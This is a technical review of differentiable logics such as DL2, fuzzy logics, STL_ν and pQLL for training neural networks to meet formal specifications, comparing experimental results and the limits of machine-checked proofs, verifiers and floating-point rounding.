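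### Choosing a threshold

To get a yes-or-no verdict, Capucci and colleagues propose that a network satisfies φ if and only if the provability of φ is positive. But provability is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss, so it is positive whenever the loss is finite. A comparison violated by 100 has provability $e^{-100}$ and still counts as satisfied. A network with finite outputs therefore passes this test for every specification made of comparisons between its outputs.

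A provability of at least 1, which means a loss of at most 0, is a more informative threshold. For a single comparison it is exactly right. For a conjunction it is too strict. Two conditions that are each satisfied with a loss of −0.1 have a joint loss of

$$-0.1 + \frac{\log 2}{p},$$

which is 0.59 at $p = 1$ and −0.03 at $p = 10$. At $p = 1$, then, two true conditions have a conjunction that counts as false. With $n$ conjuncts the extra term is $(\log n)/p$. For a classifier of digits, the correct score must beat nine others, so at $p = 1$ equal leads would have to be at least 2.2. If each lead is only 0.1, $p$ must be at least 22. An equation can never have a negative loss, since the loss of $s = t$ is the distance between $s$ and $t$. The conjunction of two true equations therefore has a positive loss at every finite $p$.

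Despite these errors, all the comparisons in a conjunction hold if its loss is 0 or less, because the smoothed maximum is never below the true one.

At finite $p$, a disjunction can count as true when all its disjuncts are false, which is the dangerous kind of error. If two conditions are each violated by 0.1, their disjunction has a loss of −0.59 at $p = 1$ and counts as true. The collision-avoidance requirement says that the network must advise one of four turns. If each of these four conditions is violated by 1, their disjunction has a loss of $1 - \log 4 \approx -0.39$ at $p = 1$ and also counts as true. So the threshold isn't Boolean adequate at finite $p$ for formulas with "or", even though $e^{-L}$ exactly equals their provability.

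The paper says in passing that the soft conjunction respects the threshold 1, which apparently means that the conjunction of two values of at least 1 is also at least 1. This is true only at $p = \infty$. At $p = 1$, for example, the conjunction of 1 and 1 is ½.

The right hardness depends on the scale of the losses. Computing a formula at $p = 10$ gives the same result as multiplying all the basic losses by 10, computing at $p = 1$, and dividing by 10. A margin of 0.1 at $p = 10$ is therefore equivalent to a margin of 1 at $p = 1$. Capucci and colleagues prove more generally that all finite values of $p$ give isomorphic structures. They suggest training with a finite $p$ and testing with $p = \infty$, where ∧ and ∨ are exact and the threshold works for comparisons joined by them. Negation then causes a problem only when the loss is exactly 0, as in STL_ν.

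The paper also prints two formulas the wrong way round, which matters to anyone implementing the logic. In its table of connectives, conjunction approaches the maximum loss, and its Vehicle code agrees. But the equation that defines the two connectives for losses gives conjunction the formula for "or". With that formula at $p = 1$, a violated condition with a loss of 1 and a satisfied condition with a loss of −5 would have a joint loss of about −5.002, so the violated condition would have almost no effect. The printed derivatives contain the same swap, which would give the better-satisfied conjunct the larger gradient.

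The theorem also covers only one input at a time, because each input has its own axioms. One could join sampled inputs by ∧, but joining a thousand could add as much as $6.9/p$ to the loss and would still leave the rest of the cube unexamined.

Capucci and colleagues hope to add quantifiers in which each variable has its own hardness. They point out that the usual training objective already mixes two kinds of quantifier, since it takes a maximum over the cube and an average over the data. They describe the average as a quantifier with $p = 1$. On the scale of losses, though, $p = 1$ gives the logarithm of the average of $e^{L}$, and the plain average is the limit as $p$ tends to 0.

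### How much of pQLL Rocq has checked

The pQLL paper gives pen-and-paper proofs and has no accompanying code. Janis Bailitis and colleagues, including four of the people behind the earlier Rocq framework, have started to mechanise the logic. They reported on this work in *Towards Quantitative Logics in Rocq* (2026) at the Rocqshop, a workshop for Rocq users. According to its *1st Call for Contributions and Participation*, the workshop is for informal presentations rather than traditional research papers.

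According to Capucci and colleagues, the mechanisation covers the calculus, the calculation of validity and the cut-elimination theorem. It closely follows an existing Rocq formalisation of linear logic by Olivier Laurent. Bailitis and colleagues kept the numbers out of the definition of a proof and wrote a separate recursive function that computes the validity of a finished proof. Their cut-elimination argument could then keep the structure of Laurent's, with an added argument about how removing the cuts increases validity.

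Cut elimination has many cases that are easy to get wrong on paper, so it is a sensible theorem to formalize first. But it concerns only the calculus, not networks or losses. The paper proves by hand the two results that link the calculus to training, which are grounded completeness and the equation between $e^{-L}$ and provability. Both are short inductions or direct consequences of earlier results. Anyone stating them in Rocq would first have to decide which of the two swapped formulas is the conjunction.

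Another written proof, that the provability of a sequent converges to its provability at $p = \infty$ as $p$ grows, needs an extra step. The paper follows a single proof of the sequent as $p$ changes. But provability is the highest validity among all proofs of the sequent, and the best proof can be different for each $p$. The argument therefore also needs a fixed, finite set of proofs that always includes a best one. The paper's result on finite search should supply this set, but the paper doesn't cite that result in the convergence proof.

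## 2022 to 2026: training experiments with these logics

The theorems about pQLL don't imply that a network trained with it will satisfy more of its specification than one trained with DL2 or a fuzzy logic, and Capucci and colleagues leave that question to experiments. Apart from the Edinburgh trajectory experiments, which only compared training with one logic to training without any, the main evidence comes from three studies of small image classifiers. In the newest study, pQLL did best on several specifications, sometimes by a wide margin, but the properties proved in Rocq were poor predictors of how the other logics ranked.

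### Accuracy, attacks and proofs

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, defined the measures that the later studies use. Accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack score, which they call constraint security, is the share for which a search of the ε-cube finds no violation. The verified score, which they call constraint satisfaction, is the share for which a verifier proves that there is none. On the same images, the attack score is never lower than the verified score, because a search can't find a violation where the verifier has proved there is none.

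Casadio and colleagues used DL2 for every logical loss and varied the specification. They trained networks with 30 hidden neurons on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and on German traffic signs, then ran Marabou on 200 test images from each. With ordinary training, Marabou verified ε-δ robustness for 0.5% of the clothing images and none of the traffic signs. Training on that specification raised these figures to 65.8% and 24.0%.

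Training on a Lipschitz specification, which limits the change in the output to $L$ times the change in the input, raised the same two scores to 100% and 97%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 10$, the Lipschitz specification let the output move by at most 1, while the ε-δ specification allowed 10. Training for a limit ten times tighter than the one Marabou checked helps to explain the higher scores. However, the network didn't satisfy the Lipschitz specification itself for any image.

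Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, showed that an attack score can greatly overstate how often a network satisfies a property. They trained networks on MNIST to keep the correct digit's score at 3 or more under pixel changes of up to 0.4. The attack score was 100% for both DL2 and a fuzzy logic. With 30 seconds for each of 500 images, Marabou proved the property for 73 images with DL2 and 27 with the fuzzy logic. It found violations for 283 and 266 images respectively, and ran out of time on the rest. The paper reports proof rates of 20.5% and 9.2%, which exclude the timeouts.

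Flinkow and colleagues added STL_ν and pQLL in a 2026 study. The table gives the study's results for classification robustness on MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.2. All figures are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

| Logic | Accuracy | Attack score, own logic | Attack score, pQLL attack | Verified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
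| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager, $p = 2$ | 97.5 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| STL_ν, $\nu = 5$ | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| pQLL, $p = 5$ | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

When attacks used pQLL's loss, they found violations for nearly every image in the networks trained with fuzzy logics. Attacks on the same networks with the fuzzy logics' own losses had missed these violations, which made the fuzzy logics look best. Random sampling is an even weaker test. The network trained without a logic had a verified score of zero, yet it still classified the image correctly after 94% of random changes.

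pQLL's lead here is large but uncertain. The standard deviation of its verified score across the five runs is 23 percentage points.

### Where pQLL is ahead and where it isn't

The results for the other specifications are more mixed. On Fashion-MNIST, one requires an item of clothing to score higher as its own class than as any kind of footwear, and vice versa. Two more concern photographs of a die with three visible faces. Since opposite faces can't both be visible, one specification forbids the network from predicting both ("not both"), and the other requires it to predict exactly one of them ("exactly one"). The last type only requires the correct class's score to stay above a threshold. The table shows verified scores in per cent, with $\nu = 5$ and $p = 5$. A dash means the study didn't test any fuzzy logics.

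| Specification | No logic | DL2 | Best fuzzy logic | STL_ν | pQLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, MNIST | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Classification, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Clothing and footwear | 19.0 | 31.0 | – | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Dice, exactly one | 6.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Dice, not both | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
| Threshold, MNIST | 2.0 | 24.2 | – | 93.4 | 93.4 |
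| Threshold, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 15.2 | – | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Flinkow and colleagues' full results don't support their claim that pQLL has substantially higher verified scores than its competitors on every constraint they test. STL_ν scores slightly higher on "not both" and ties with pQLL on the threshold specifications, where both logics give the same loss because the specifications contain no "and" or "or". The dice results are also noisy because there are only 68 test images.

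Capucci and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a low logical loss does not lead to good verification results with any of the most popular logics. That is true of classification robustness. On "exactly one", DL2 and all four fuzzy logics did slightly worse than training without a logic, although they scored 86% to 92% under their own attacks. The claim does not hold for STL_ν on the last three specifications in the table.

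The networks trained with the Gödel and Łukasiewicz logics have exactly the same accuracy and verified scores on "not both" as the networks trained without a logic, including the standard deviations. The losses from these two logics probably supplied no gradient at any point in training, so they had no effect on the networks.

### Satisfying a formula without learning what it was for

A high verified score on the threshold specifications may also mean only that the network has added a large constant to all ten digit scores. Every score then clears the threshold, while the predictions and the prediction loss stay the same. Flinkow and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that high scores for all the digits satisfy this property trivially.

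STL_ν and pQLL here use the threshold minus the score as their loss, which keeps falling without limit as such a shift grows. DL2's loss stops at zero once the score reaches the threshold. That difference could explain much of the gap between 15% and 99% on Fashion-MNIST. The verified score can't be used to tell a shifted network from a robust one.

A network can also satisfy an implication by making its premise false. The 2024 study trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with rules such as "if the probability of cat is at least 0.1, then dog is at least as probable as frog". With Łukasiewicz logic, the attack score rose from 37% to 97%, but accuracy fell from 63% to 19%. The network had learned to give "cat" a low probability even for pictures of cats.

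DL2 raised the attack score to only 62%, but its accuracy was 66%, slightly above the baseline. Its arithmetic suggests why. By DL2's rules, the loss of the cat rule is essentially

$$\max(\text{cat} - 0.1,\, 0)\cdot\max(\text{frog} - \text{dog},\, 0).$$

If cat has probability 0.9 and frog's probability exceeds dog's by 0.05, the derivative is 0.05 with respect to cat and 0.8 with respect to frog. Training therefore mostly corrects the probabilities of frog and dog. The study's theoretical comparison doesn't show this because it analyses a different formula, $y(1 - x)$, which assumes a negation that DL2 doesn't have.

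The problem doesn't always lower accuracy. Another specification was meant to teach a network about even and odd digits. With four of the fuzzy logics, the networks gave most of the probability to digits of one parity, regardless of the image. For a picture of a 7, a network could assign 0.25 to "7" and 0.15 to each of the five even digits. It would still predict 7 and satisfy the formula. Accuracy stayed near 91%, and the attack scores were above 99%.

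### The logic or the choices around it

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, reported that the weight of the logical loss is hard to tune and strongly affects how well each logic works. They chose this weight by grid search and applied the constraints only to training images, few of which violated them. For the 2024 study, they added a search for violations and used GradNorm to adjust the loss weights during training.

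The 2026 study uses a simpler rule, which sets the weight so that the logical gradient is always half as large as the prediction gradient. Multiplying the logical loss by ten then makes no difference to training, so no logic gains an advantage just because its loss values are larger. But the rule can't help when the logical gradient is zero, and it doesn't change how a logic divides its gradient among the conjuncts.

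Every logic also had the same learning rate, 0.001, and the same attack settings, although settings that suit one logic may not suit another. The 2024 study concluded that it may be impossible to name a best logic for arbitrary constraints, data and networks, because so many settings affect the outcome.

Attack strength is especially hard to separate from the logic, because during training the attack searches for inputs that increase the logic's own loss. With a fuzzy or DL2 loss, a search that starts at an input satisfying the property gets stuck, as in the one-weight example, while STL_ν and pQLL still have a slope there. Training all the logics on violations found by the same attack could show whether the search or the weight update matters more. The 2026 study used a common attack only for testing.

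The choice of specification can matter as much as the choice of logic. When Marabou checked only half the pixel change used in training, DL2's verified score for clothing and footwear rose from 31% to 86%, almost the same as pQLL's at the full change. Casadio's Lipschitz result fits this pattern. But training on a larger change than the one checked isn't always enough. For MNIST classification, checking half the change gave verified scores of 88% for pQLL and 39% for DL2, but only 1.4% for STL_ν and still 0% for the fuzzy logics.

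The logic therefore does seem to matter for classification robustness. However, the loss that pQLL produces there is familiar. Let $y_0, \dots, y_9$ be the network's scores and $c$ the correct digit. The specification requires $y_c \ge y_i$ for every $i$, and its loss (lower is truer) is

$$\frac{1}{p}\log \sum_{i=0}^{9} e^{\,p(y_i - y_c)}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is exactly cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss for classifiers. At $p = 5$ it is one fifth of the cross-entropy computed on scores multiplied by five. Minimising it at the worst input found is almost the same as ordinary adversarial training, the method for which Madry and colleagues proposed their search. The 2026 study doesn't include adversarial training as a baseline, so it can't show that pQLL improves on that method.

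In tests by Casadio and colleagues, networks trained adversarially with cross-entropy withstood attacks better than networks trained with DL2's loss for ε-δ robustness, although adversarial training reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 88.2% to 85.1%. pQLL adds a way to derive similar losses for other specifications. For the clothing and footwear specification, its loss compares the correct class only with the classes in the other group, and this produced one of pQLL's clearest leads.

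### Choosing a logic by experiment or by theory

The argument for choosing a logic by experiment relies mainly on the 2024 study. One of its tests used traffic signs divided into six groups, such as speed limits and danger signs. Each group's total probability had to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98, so that any mistakes would stay within a group. Accuracy was about 98% with every logic. The attack scores were 94.2% for Łukasiewicz, 93.6% for Gödel, 93.1% for Yager, 92.8% for product logic and 88.6% for DL2, compared with 63.6% without a logic.

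The only two shadow-lifting logics, DL2 and product logic, ranked last. The study also measured "consistency", the average truth value of formulas that are always true in ordinary logic. Łukasiewicz logic had the highest consistency (0.93) and Gödel logic the lowest (0.60), yet they took the top two places. Flinkow and colleagues concluded that such properties matter less than strong derivatives. But DL2's conjunction has a derivative of 1 everywhere, so this test doesn't clearly support that conclusion either. The differences among the fuzzy logics are also small, and the paper gives only one figure for each, from whichever of the last few rounds of training did best on the test images.

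The 2026 study, which shares two authors with the earlier one, concluded that its experiments confirm the value of shadow-lifting. Product logic is again a counterexample, since it did no better than Gödel logic on MNIST and barely better on the dice. STL_ν is shadow-lifting at equal values but failed on classification. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that it failed because its gradient often points in a different direction from the exact maximum's. But Gödel logic, which uses the exact minimum and maximum, also failed.

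Boolean adequacy doesn't predict the results either. Gödel and product logic have it, at least in the language of the 2024 Rocq proofs, but their verified score on MNIST was zero. pQLL at $p = 5$ lacks it for formulas with "or", but did best. The most helpful feature seems to be a slope that continues after a condition is satisfied. In STL_ν and pQLL, this slope comes from the rule for comparisons, which shadow-lifting doesn't cover.

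The experiments don't always use the formalised logics. Affeldt and colleagues note that the 2024 study's definitions differ slightly from theirs and that the study omits STL_ν. The study's fuzzy comparison, which divides the violation by $|a| + |b|$, gives the same values as the Rocq formula once the sign error in the Rocq formula is corrected. The implication operators differ more, since the study pairs the product conjunction with $1 - x + xy$, whereas the Rocq version of product logic uses $y/x$ when $x > y$.

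The 2026 study mostly adopts the Rocq definitions for fuzzy logics, but it has to change the specification for STL_ν because classification robustness includes the trivial comparison $y_c \ge y_c$, whose truth value is 0. When all the other comparisons hold, this 0 is the lowest value, so the whole conjunction becomes 0 and the gradient is lost. In the dice formulas, the printed pQLL definitions make the proposition for a face true when its score is negative. "Exactly one" means the same thing with either sign, but "not both" would become "at least one" unless the code reverses the sign.

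Affeldt and colleagues answer the empirical case by arguing that experiments "cannot provide a clear principled answer" to how one should design a logic. The logics differ at once in their ranges, their connectives and what they count as true, so a better score doesn't show which difference caused it. The 2026 study has this problem and acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of an unbounded range from that of approximating the minimum and maximum. The approximation was expected to help, but on clothing and footwear the softest version of pQLL, $p = 1$, did best, with a verified score of 97%.

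Theory hasn't yet provided the explanation either. Capucci and Komendantskaya, who wrote the 2026 study with two others, also helped develop pQLL, and in the paper the four name the lack of an adequate explanation for pQLL's performance as the biggest limitation. They would like a theorem that bounds how far a network can violate the exact specification, given its loss on test data. Engineers could then predict the outcome of verification from a number that is much faster to compute. In this study, training took about three and a half days and verification almost nine.

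## What a proved loss guarantees about a trained network

On its own, a theorem about a differentiable logic guarantees nothing about a particular trained network. It covers one step of a longer process. Someone writes a formula for an intention, such as keeping a car on the road. Software turns the formula into a loss and the loss into running code. Training searches for inputs with a high loss and uses gradient descent to reduce the loss there. The network then becomes part of a larger system. A mistake at any step can make the system unsafe, even if every proof about the logic is correct.

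### What training leaves open

The strongest proofs cover the step from formula to loss. Chevallier and colleagues proved Boolean adequacy for their temporal loss in Isabelle. Affeldt and colleagues proved it in Rocq for four of the logics in their 2024 framework, though for two of those the proof holds only without negation. Capucci and colleagues proved by hand that pQLL's loss matches the validity of the best proof, but only for formulas without quantifiers.

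Proofs about the running code cover less. Isabelle can generate the code for a loss from its definition. The standard algorithm for computing gradients is backpropagation. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves in the proof assistant Lean that backpropagation returns the correct derivative for any network built from operations whose own derivative rules are correct. The theorem applies to exact real numbers and does not cover the GPU programs that do the fast arithmetic.

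All these results concern the loss at a given input. The words "for all inputs" in a specification become a search, which can examine only finitely many of them. Suppose that a network's output must be at most 0.5 for every $x$ between 0 and 1, and that training has produced

$$f(x) = 25\,r(x - 0.52) - 50\,r(x - 0.55) + 25\,r(x - 0.58), \qquad r(u) = \max(u, 0).$$

The function $r$, called ReLU, is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. The network's output is 0 up to $x = 0.52$, rises to 0.75 at $x = 0.55$, and is 0 again from $x = 0.58$ onwards. The output is 0 at each of the eleven test inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, so DL2's loss, $\max(f(x) - 0.5,\, 0)$, is also zero at all of them, although the network violates its specification between 0.54 and 0.56.

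A gradient search from those eleven inputs wouldn't find the violation either, because the output is flat around each of them. Random starting points help only a little. With a loss such as pQLL's, which still has a slope after a condition is satisfied, the search has to start on the bump, which takes up 6% of the interval. Ten random starts all miss it with probability 54%. DL2's loss is zero wherever the specification holds, so the search has to start inside the violating region, and ten random starts all miss it with probability 82%.

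In one dimension, a limit on the slope would solve the problem. This function is never steeper than 25, so if the tested inputs are 0.04 apart and the output is zero at each of them, it can rise to at most 0.5 in between. Getting zero at 26 evenly spaced inputs would then prove the specification. This network would fail the test because its output at 0.56 is 0.5. The method doesn't scale to images, because for a picture with 784 pixels, a grid with only two values per pixel has about $10^{236}$ points.

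No theorem guarantees that training will reach a low loss, either. The prediction loss can outweigh the logical one, as it did for the one-weight network that settled at 2.95. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* mentions a convergence proof in Rocq, but only for a single-layer perceptron. The survey also cites an experiment by Pham and colleagues in which repeating one training run on different platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9%. Evidence about one trained network therefore may not apply to another, even one trained with the same code and data.

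A loss can also be low when violations are large. In DL2, if two alternatives each fail by 0.1, their joint loss is only 0.01. The gap can be even larger when losses are averaged. If ten images out of 10,000 have a loss of 1 and the rest have none, the average is 0.001.

### Verification after training

If a verifier proves the formula for every input in a region, that guarantee holds however the network got its weights, so most of these problems don't affect it. A faulty loss makes the network less likely to pass verification, but it can't make the verifier accept a network that should fail.

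The theorems about differentiable logics help engineers train networks that can pass verification, and if a network fails, they rule out one possible cause. When verification succeeds, the theorems are not part of the argument that the network is safe. When verification doesn't finish, engineers have only the weaker evidence that a search found no violation. This happened for 30% of the images in the MNIST test of pQLL.

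Marabou's treatment of the one-dimensional example shows how a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs. Each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or returns zero. Once each ReLU's behavior is fixed, the whole network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method, can find its extreme values. Three ReLUs allow eight combinations, but only four can occur here. For $x$ between 0.52 and 0.55, only the first ReLU is active, so $f(x) = 25(x - 0.52)$. Its highest value is 0.75, at $x = 0.55$, which is a counterexample. An engineer can add this input to the training data and try again.

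Suppose that this second attempt changes the weights from 25, −50 and 25 to 15, −30 and 15. The bump now reaches only 0.45, and the specification holds. To prove this, Marabou assumes in each case that the output $y$ is at least 0.5 and derives a contradiction. Between 0.52 and 0.55, the facts it needs are $0.55 - x \ge 0$, $y - 0.5 \ge 0$ and $15x - 7.8 - y = 0$. Multiplying the first by 15 and adding the other two gives

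$$15\,(0.55 - x) + (y - 0.5) + (15x - 7.8 - y) = -0.05.$$

None of the three terms on the left can be negative, so their sum can't be −0.05. Therefore, no input in this interval can give an output of 0.5 or more.

Verification is difficult because the number of cases can double with every ReLU. Verifiers avoid most of them by calculating bounds on the values inside the network, which often show that a ReLU can't switch within the region. But the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

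### Checking the verifier

A verifier is itself a large program that may have bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A team built the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Nobody needs to trust such a program if it supplies evidence that a simpler program can check.

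A reported violation is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. The evidence for a proof of safety can be a list of multipliers, like the 15, 1 and 1 above. By the Farkas lemma, suitable multipliers exist for every system of linear constraints that has no solution. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, though finding them may take a long search.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues used this idea in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) to make Marabou record its proofs. Each proof is a tree in which every fork splits the problem into the two possible states of one ReLU, and every leaf holds the multipliers that refute one case. The tree also records the limits that Marabou derived. If a leaf fails the check, the user gets a warning, and another solver can supply a new proof for that leaf alone.

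Their checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so it could make rounding errors of its own. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a language for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic. The group proved that any leaf that passes the check has no solution, that the two branches of a fork cover every possibility, and that all eight of Marabou's rules for deriving limits from a ReLU are correct.

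The theorem combining these results remains future work. It would state that if the checker accepts a whole tree, no input violates the property. Until that is proved, a mistake in how the checker traverses the tree could still lead it to accept an invalid proof.

The extra certainty takes much more computing time. On 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot, the C++ checker averaged 0.05 seconds and the Imandra checker averaged 106 seconds, about 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so a faster version may be possible. But some proofs will probably always be long. Isac and colleagues point out a method that gave short proofs for every safe network would show that NP equals coNP, which would settle a major open question in complexity theory.

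### Rounding in the network itself

Even a perfect checker of this kind proves properties of a network that calculates with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after almost every operation, and its result depends on when it rounds. For example, the exact value of $ax + b$ with $a = 1 + 2^{-9}$, $x = 1 - 2^{-9}$ and $b = -1$ is $-2^{-18}$. In a format that keeps 16 binary digits, a processor that rounds the product before adding $b$ gets 1 for the product and 0 for the sum, while a processor that rounds only at the end gets the exact answer.

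*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) is a library of floating-point arithmetic with correctness proofs in Lean. One of its theorems is that adding two numbers gives their exact sum, correctly rounded, as long as the result is finite. The error is then at most half the distance between neighbouring representable numbers. These theorems cover single operations, while a large network performs millions of them. To combine the errors, we need to know the order of the operations, which ONNX, the file format that verifiers read, doesn't specify. Some software even chooses between algorithms for the same layer at run time.

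Rounding can invalidate a certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example with two tiny weights, $t$ and $-t$. The network's outputs are $tx$ and $-tx$, so its decision depends only on the sign of $x$, and at $x = 0$ the slightest change can alter it. An earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues calculates a limit on how fast the outputs can change. For this network, rounding made the limit 0, which would mean the outputs never change. The new certifier, which its developers proved correct in the programming language Dafny, uses exact fractions. It calculates a limit of about $7 \times 10^{-12}$ and does not certify the decision.

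In earlier years, the verification contest's organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another was credited with refuting it. In 2026 they required the input to meet the specification exactly, and they recalculated every output with the same software. A tool still gets full points for a counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, but that counterexample no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

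One could avoid the mismatch by reasoning directly about the rounded arithmetic. TorchLean defines a model of 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean. In a test that trained a small controller, one stage took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

TorchLean can also check robustness. On 30 questions about MNIST networks, the methods that ran in Lean proved 6, while a stronger external program reported 13, though Lean had not checked its results. Even the 6 require trusting the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because the Lean program that checked them used it and Lean's kernel can't reason about it.

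### Vehicle: from the network to the car

A network usually controls or informs something else, and people care about the behaviour of the whole. *Vehicle* demonstrates its language on a simulated car in a crosswind. The road is 6 metres wide, so the car's distance from the centre line must stay below 3. The sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25, and the wind can change by up to 1 in each time step. At each step the network receives the current sensor reading $s$ and the previous reading $s'$, and returns a change $c$ in the car's sideways velocity. The requirement is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

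$$|c + 2s - s'| < 1.25.$$

The number 1.25 comes from the car's motion. If $p$ is its current position, $p'$ the previous one and $\Delta w$ the next change in the wind, the next position is

$$2p - p' + c + \Delta w.$$

Replacing the positions with the sensor readings introduces an error of at most $2 \times 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75$. The next position is therefore less than $1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3$ from the centre. The car is still on the road and its readings are again within 3.25, so the same argument applies to the next step. The Vehicle group proved this in Agda for journeys of any length, assuming that the network meets its requirement.

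The network's inputs, however, are readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. The paper calls this mismatch between units the *embedding gap*. A verifier needs the requirement in the network's units, while the proof about the car needs it in metres. Engineers would normally write the specification separately for training, for verification and for the proof assistant. Affeldt and colleagues warn that translating properties into losses by hand has led to major discrepancies.

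With Vehicle, the user writes the specification once, in metres. The compiler turns it into a loss in DL2 or one of four fuzzy logics, into queries for the verifier Marabou, and into a statement in Agda. The car's specification produces two queries, one for each direction in which $c + 2s - s'$ could break its limit. If Marabou finds no violation, the Agda proof about the car can use the requirement. Vehicle doesn't pass the network's weights to Agda. It stores a hash of the network file, and if someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails.

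Vehicle's developers have proved in Agda that the translations to the loss and to Marabou's queries are sound, and that the two express the same property. Training therefore targets the property that the verifier checks. But these proofs cover a formal description of the languages, not the Haskell compiler that people run. The translation into Agda has no soundness proof. Agda also relies on Vehicle's unchecked report that Marabou verified the network. The developers would like to replace this trust with certificates like those that Desmartin and colleagues check.

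Finally, Vehicle treats the network's numbers as exact, and the car's safety argument leaves no margin for rounding errors because its three terms add up to exactly 3. If the real controller's output can differ from the exact one by even 0.001, the proof doesn't cover it. One remedy is to have Marabou check a bound of 1.24 instead of 1.25, which would allow for rounding errors of up to 0.01. Someone would still have to prove that the errors stay below that limit, and theorems like FloatLib's could be a starting point.

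### Proofs about average error

Another kind of machine-checked guarantee needs no formula for correct behaviour, only labelled examples. Suppose that a network misclassifies a fraction $\hat e$ of $m$ test examples, drawn independently from the same source as the inputs it will meet later. If $e$ is its true error rate, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr(e > \hat e + t) \le e^{-2mt^2},$$

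where the $e$ on the right is the base of the natural logarithm. With 10,000 test images, the true rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one, with 99% confidence. A network with 2.4% errors in the test therefore has a true error rate of at most 3.9%.

*Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) proved bounds of this kind in Rocq for trained neural networks. Such a bound describes performance on typical inputs, so it does not guarantee robustness, which depends on the worst ones. The ordinary MNIST classifiers in Flinkow's 2026 study did well on typical inputs but failed completely on robustness.

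The test examples must also be new to the network. If the error is measured on the training data instead, the right-hand side has to be multiplied by the number of networks that training could have produced. For a network with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, that number is $2^{16000}$. Even a loose bound, with $t = 0.1$ and 99% confidence, would then require about 555,000 training examples.

### Which networks and properties are within reach

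Proof assistants alone can handle only small networks. According to *Vehicle*, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers could handle networks with up to millions of neurons. The table lists some benchmarks from the 2026 contest, which show in more detail what verifiers attempt.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
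|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | keeping a controlled system stable | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | computer vision with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | classifying small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | classifying larger photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

People proposed networks of these sizes for the contest, but a tool may fail on many of the questions. The questions also differ in difficulty. Verifiers had an average of 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 question and 20 minutes for each VGGNet16 question. An answer usually covers a small region around one input, so a proof for one photograph doesn't apply to the next. The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGGNet16.

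Most properties in this field require the outputs to satisfy some linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", whenever the inputs lie within certain limits. Robustness around a given image has this form, as do rules such as those for aircraft. Properties that cover every possible input, or that compare the network's behaviour on two different inputs, are harder to verify. The contest's older specification language couldn't express a condition on two networks at once. The version introduced in the 2026 contest allows several networks and nonlinear conditions. Vehicle is more restricted because it relies on Marabou. It rejects nonlinear conditions and formulas that mix "for all" with "there exists", such as "for every situation there is a safe action".

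### Harms without a formula

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds three of the five people who developed pQLL. The programme set out to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees in critical uses by checking their behaviour against a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. That goal is much more ambitious than proving that a classifier is robust around some test images, and it depends on someone being able to write the formal statement.

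For many harms, nobody knows how to write a formula that rules them out. Vehicle's developers accept that their method doesn't easily apply to language or computer vision, because these fields lack clear criteria for a correct answer. A rule against hitting pedestrians would need a formula for which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, and people train networks because they can't write one. Robustness is a substitute, but it constrains the network only near images that people have already labelled, not on a new photograph.

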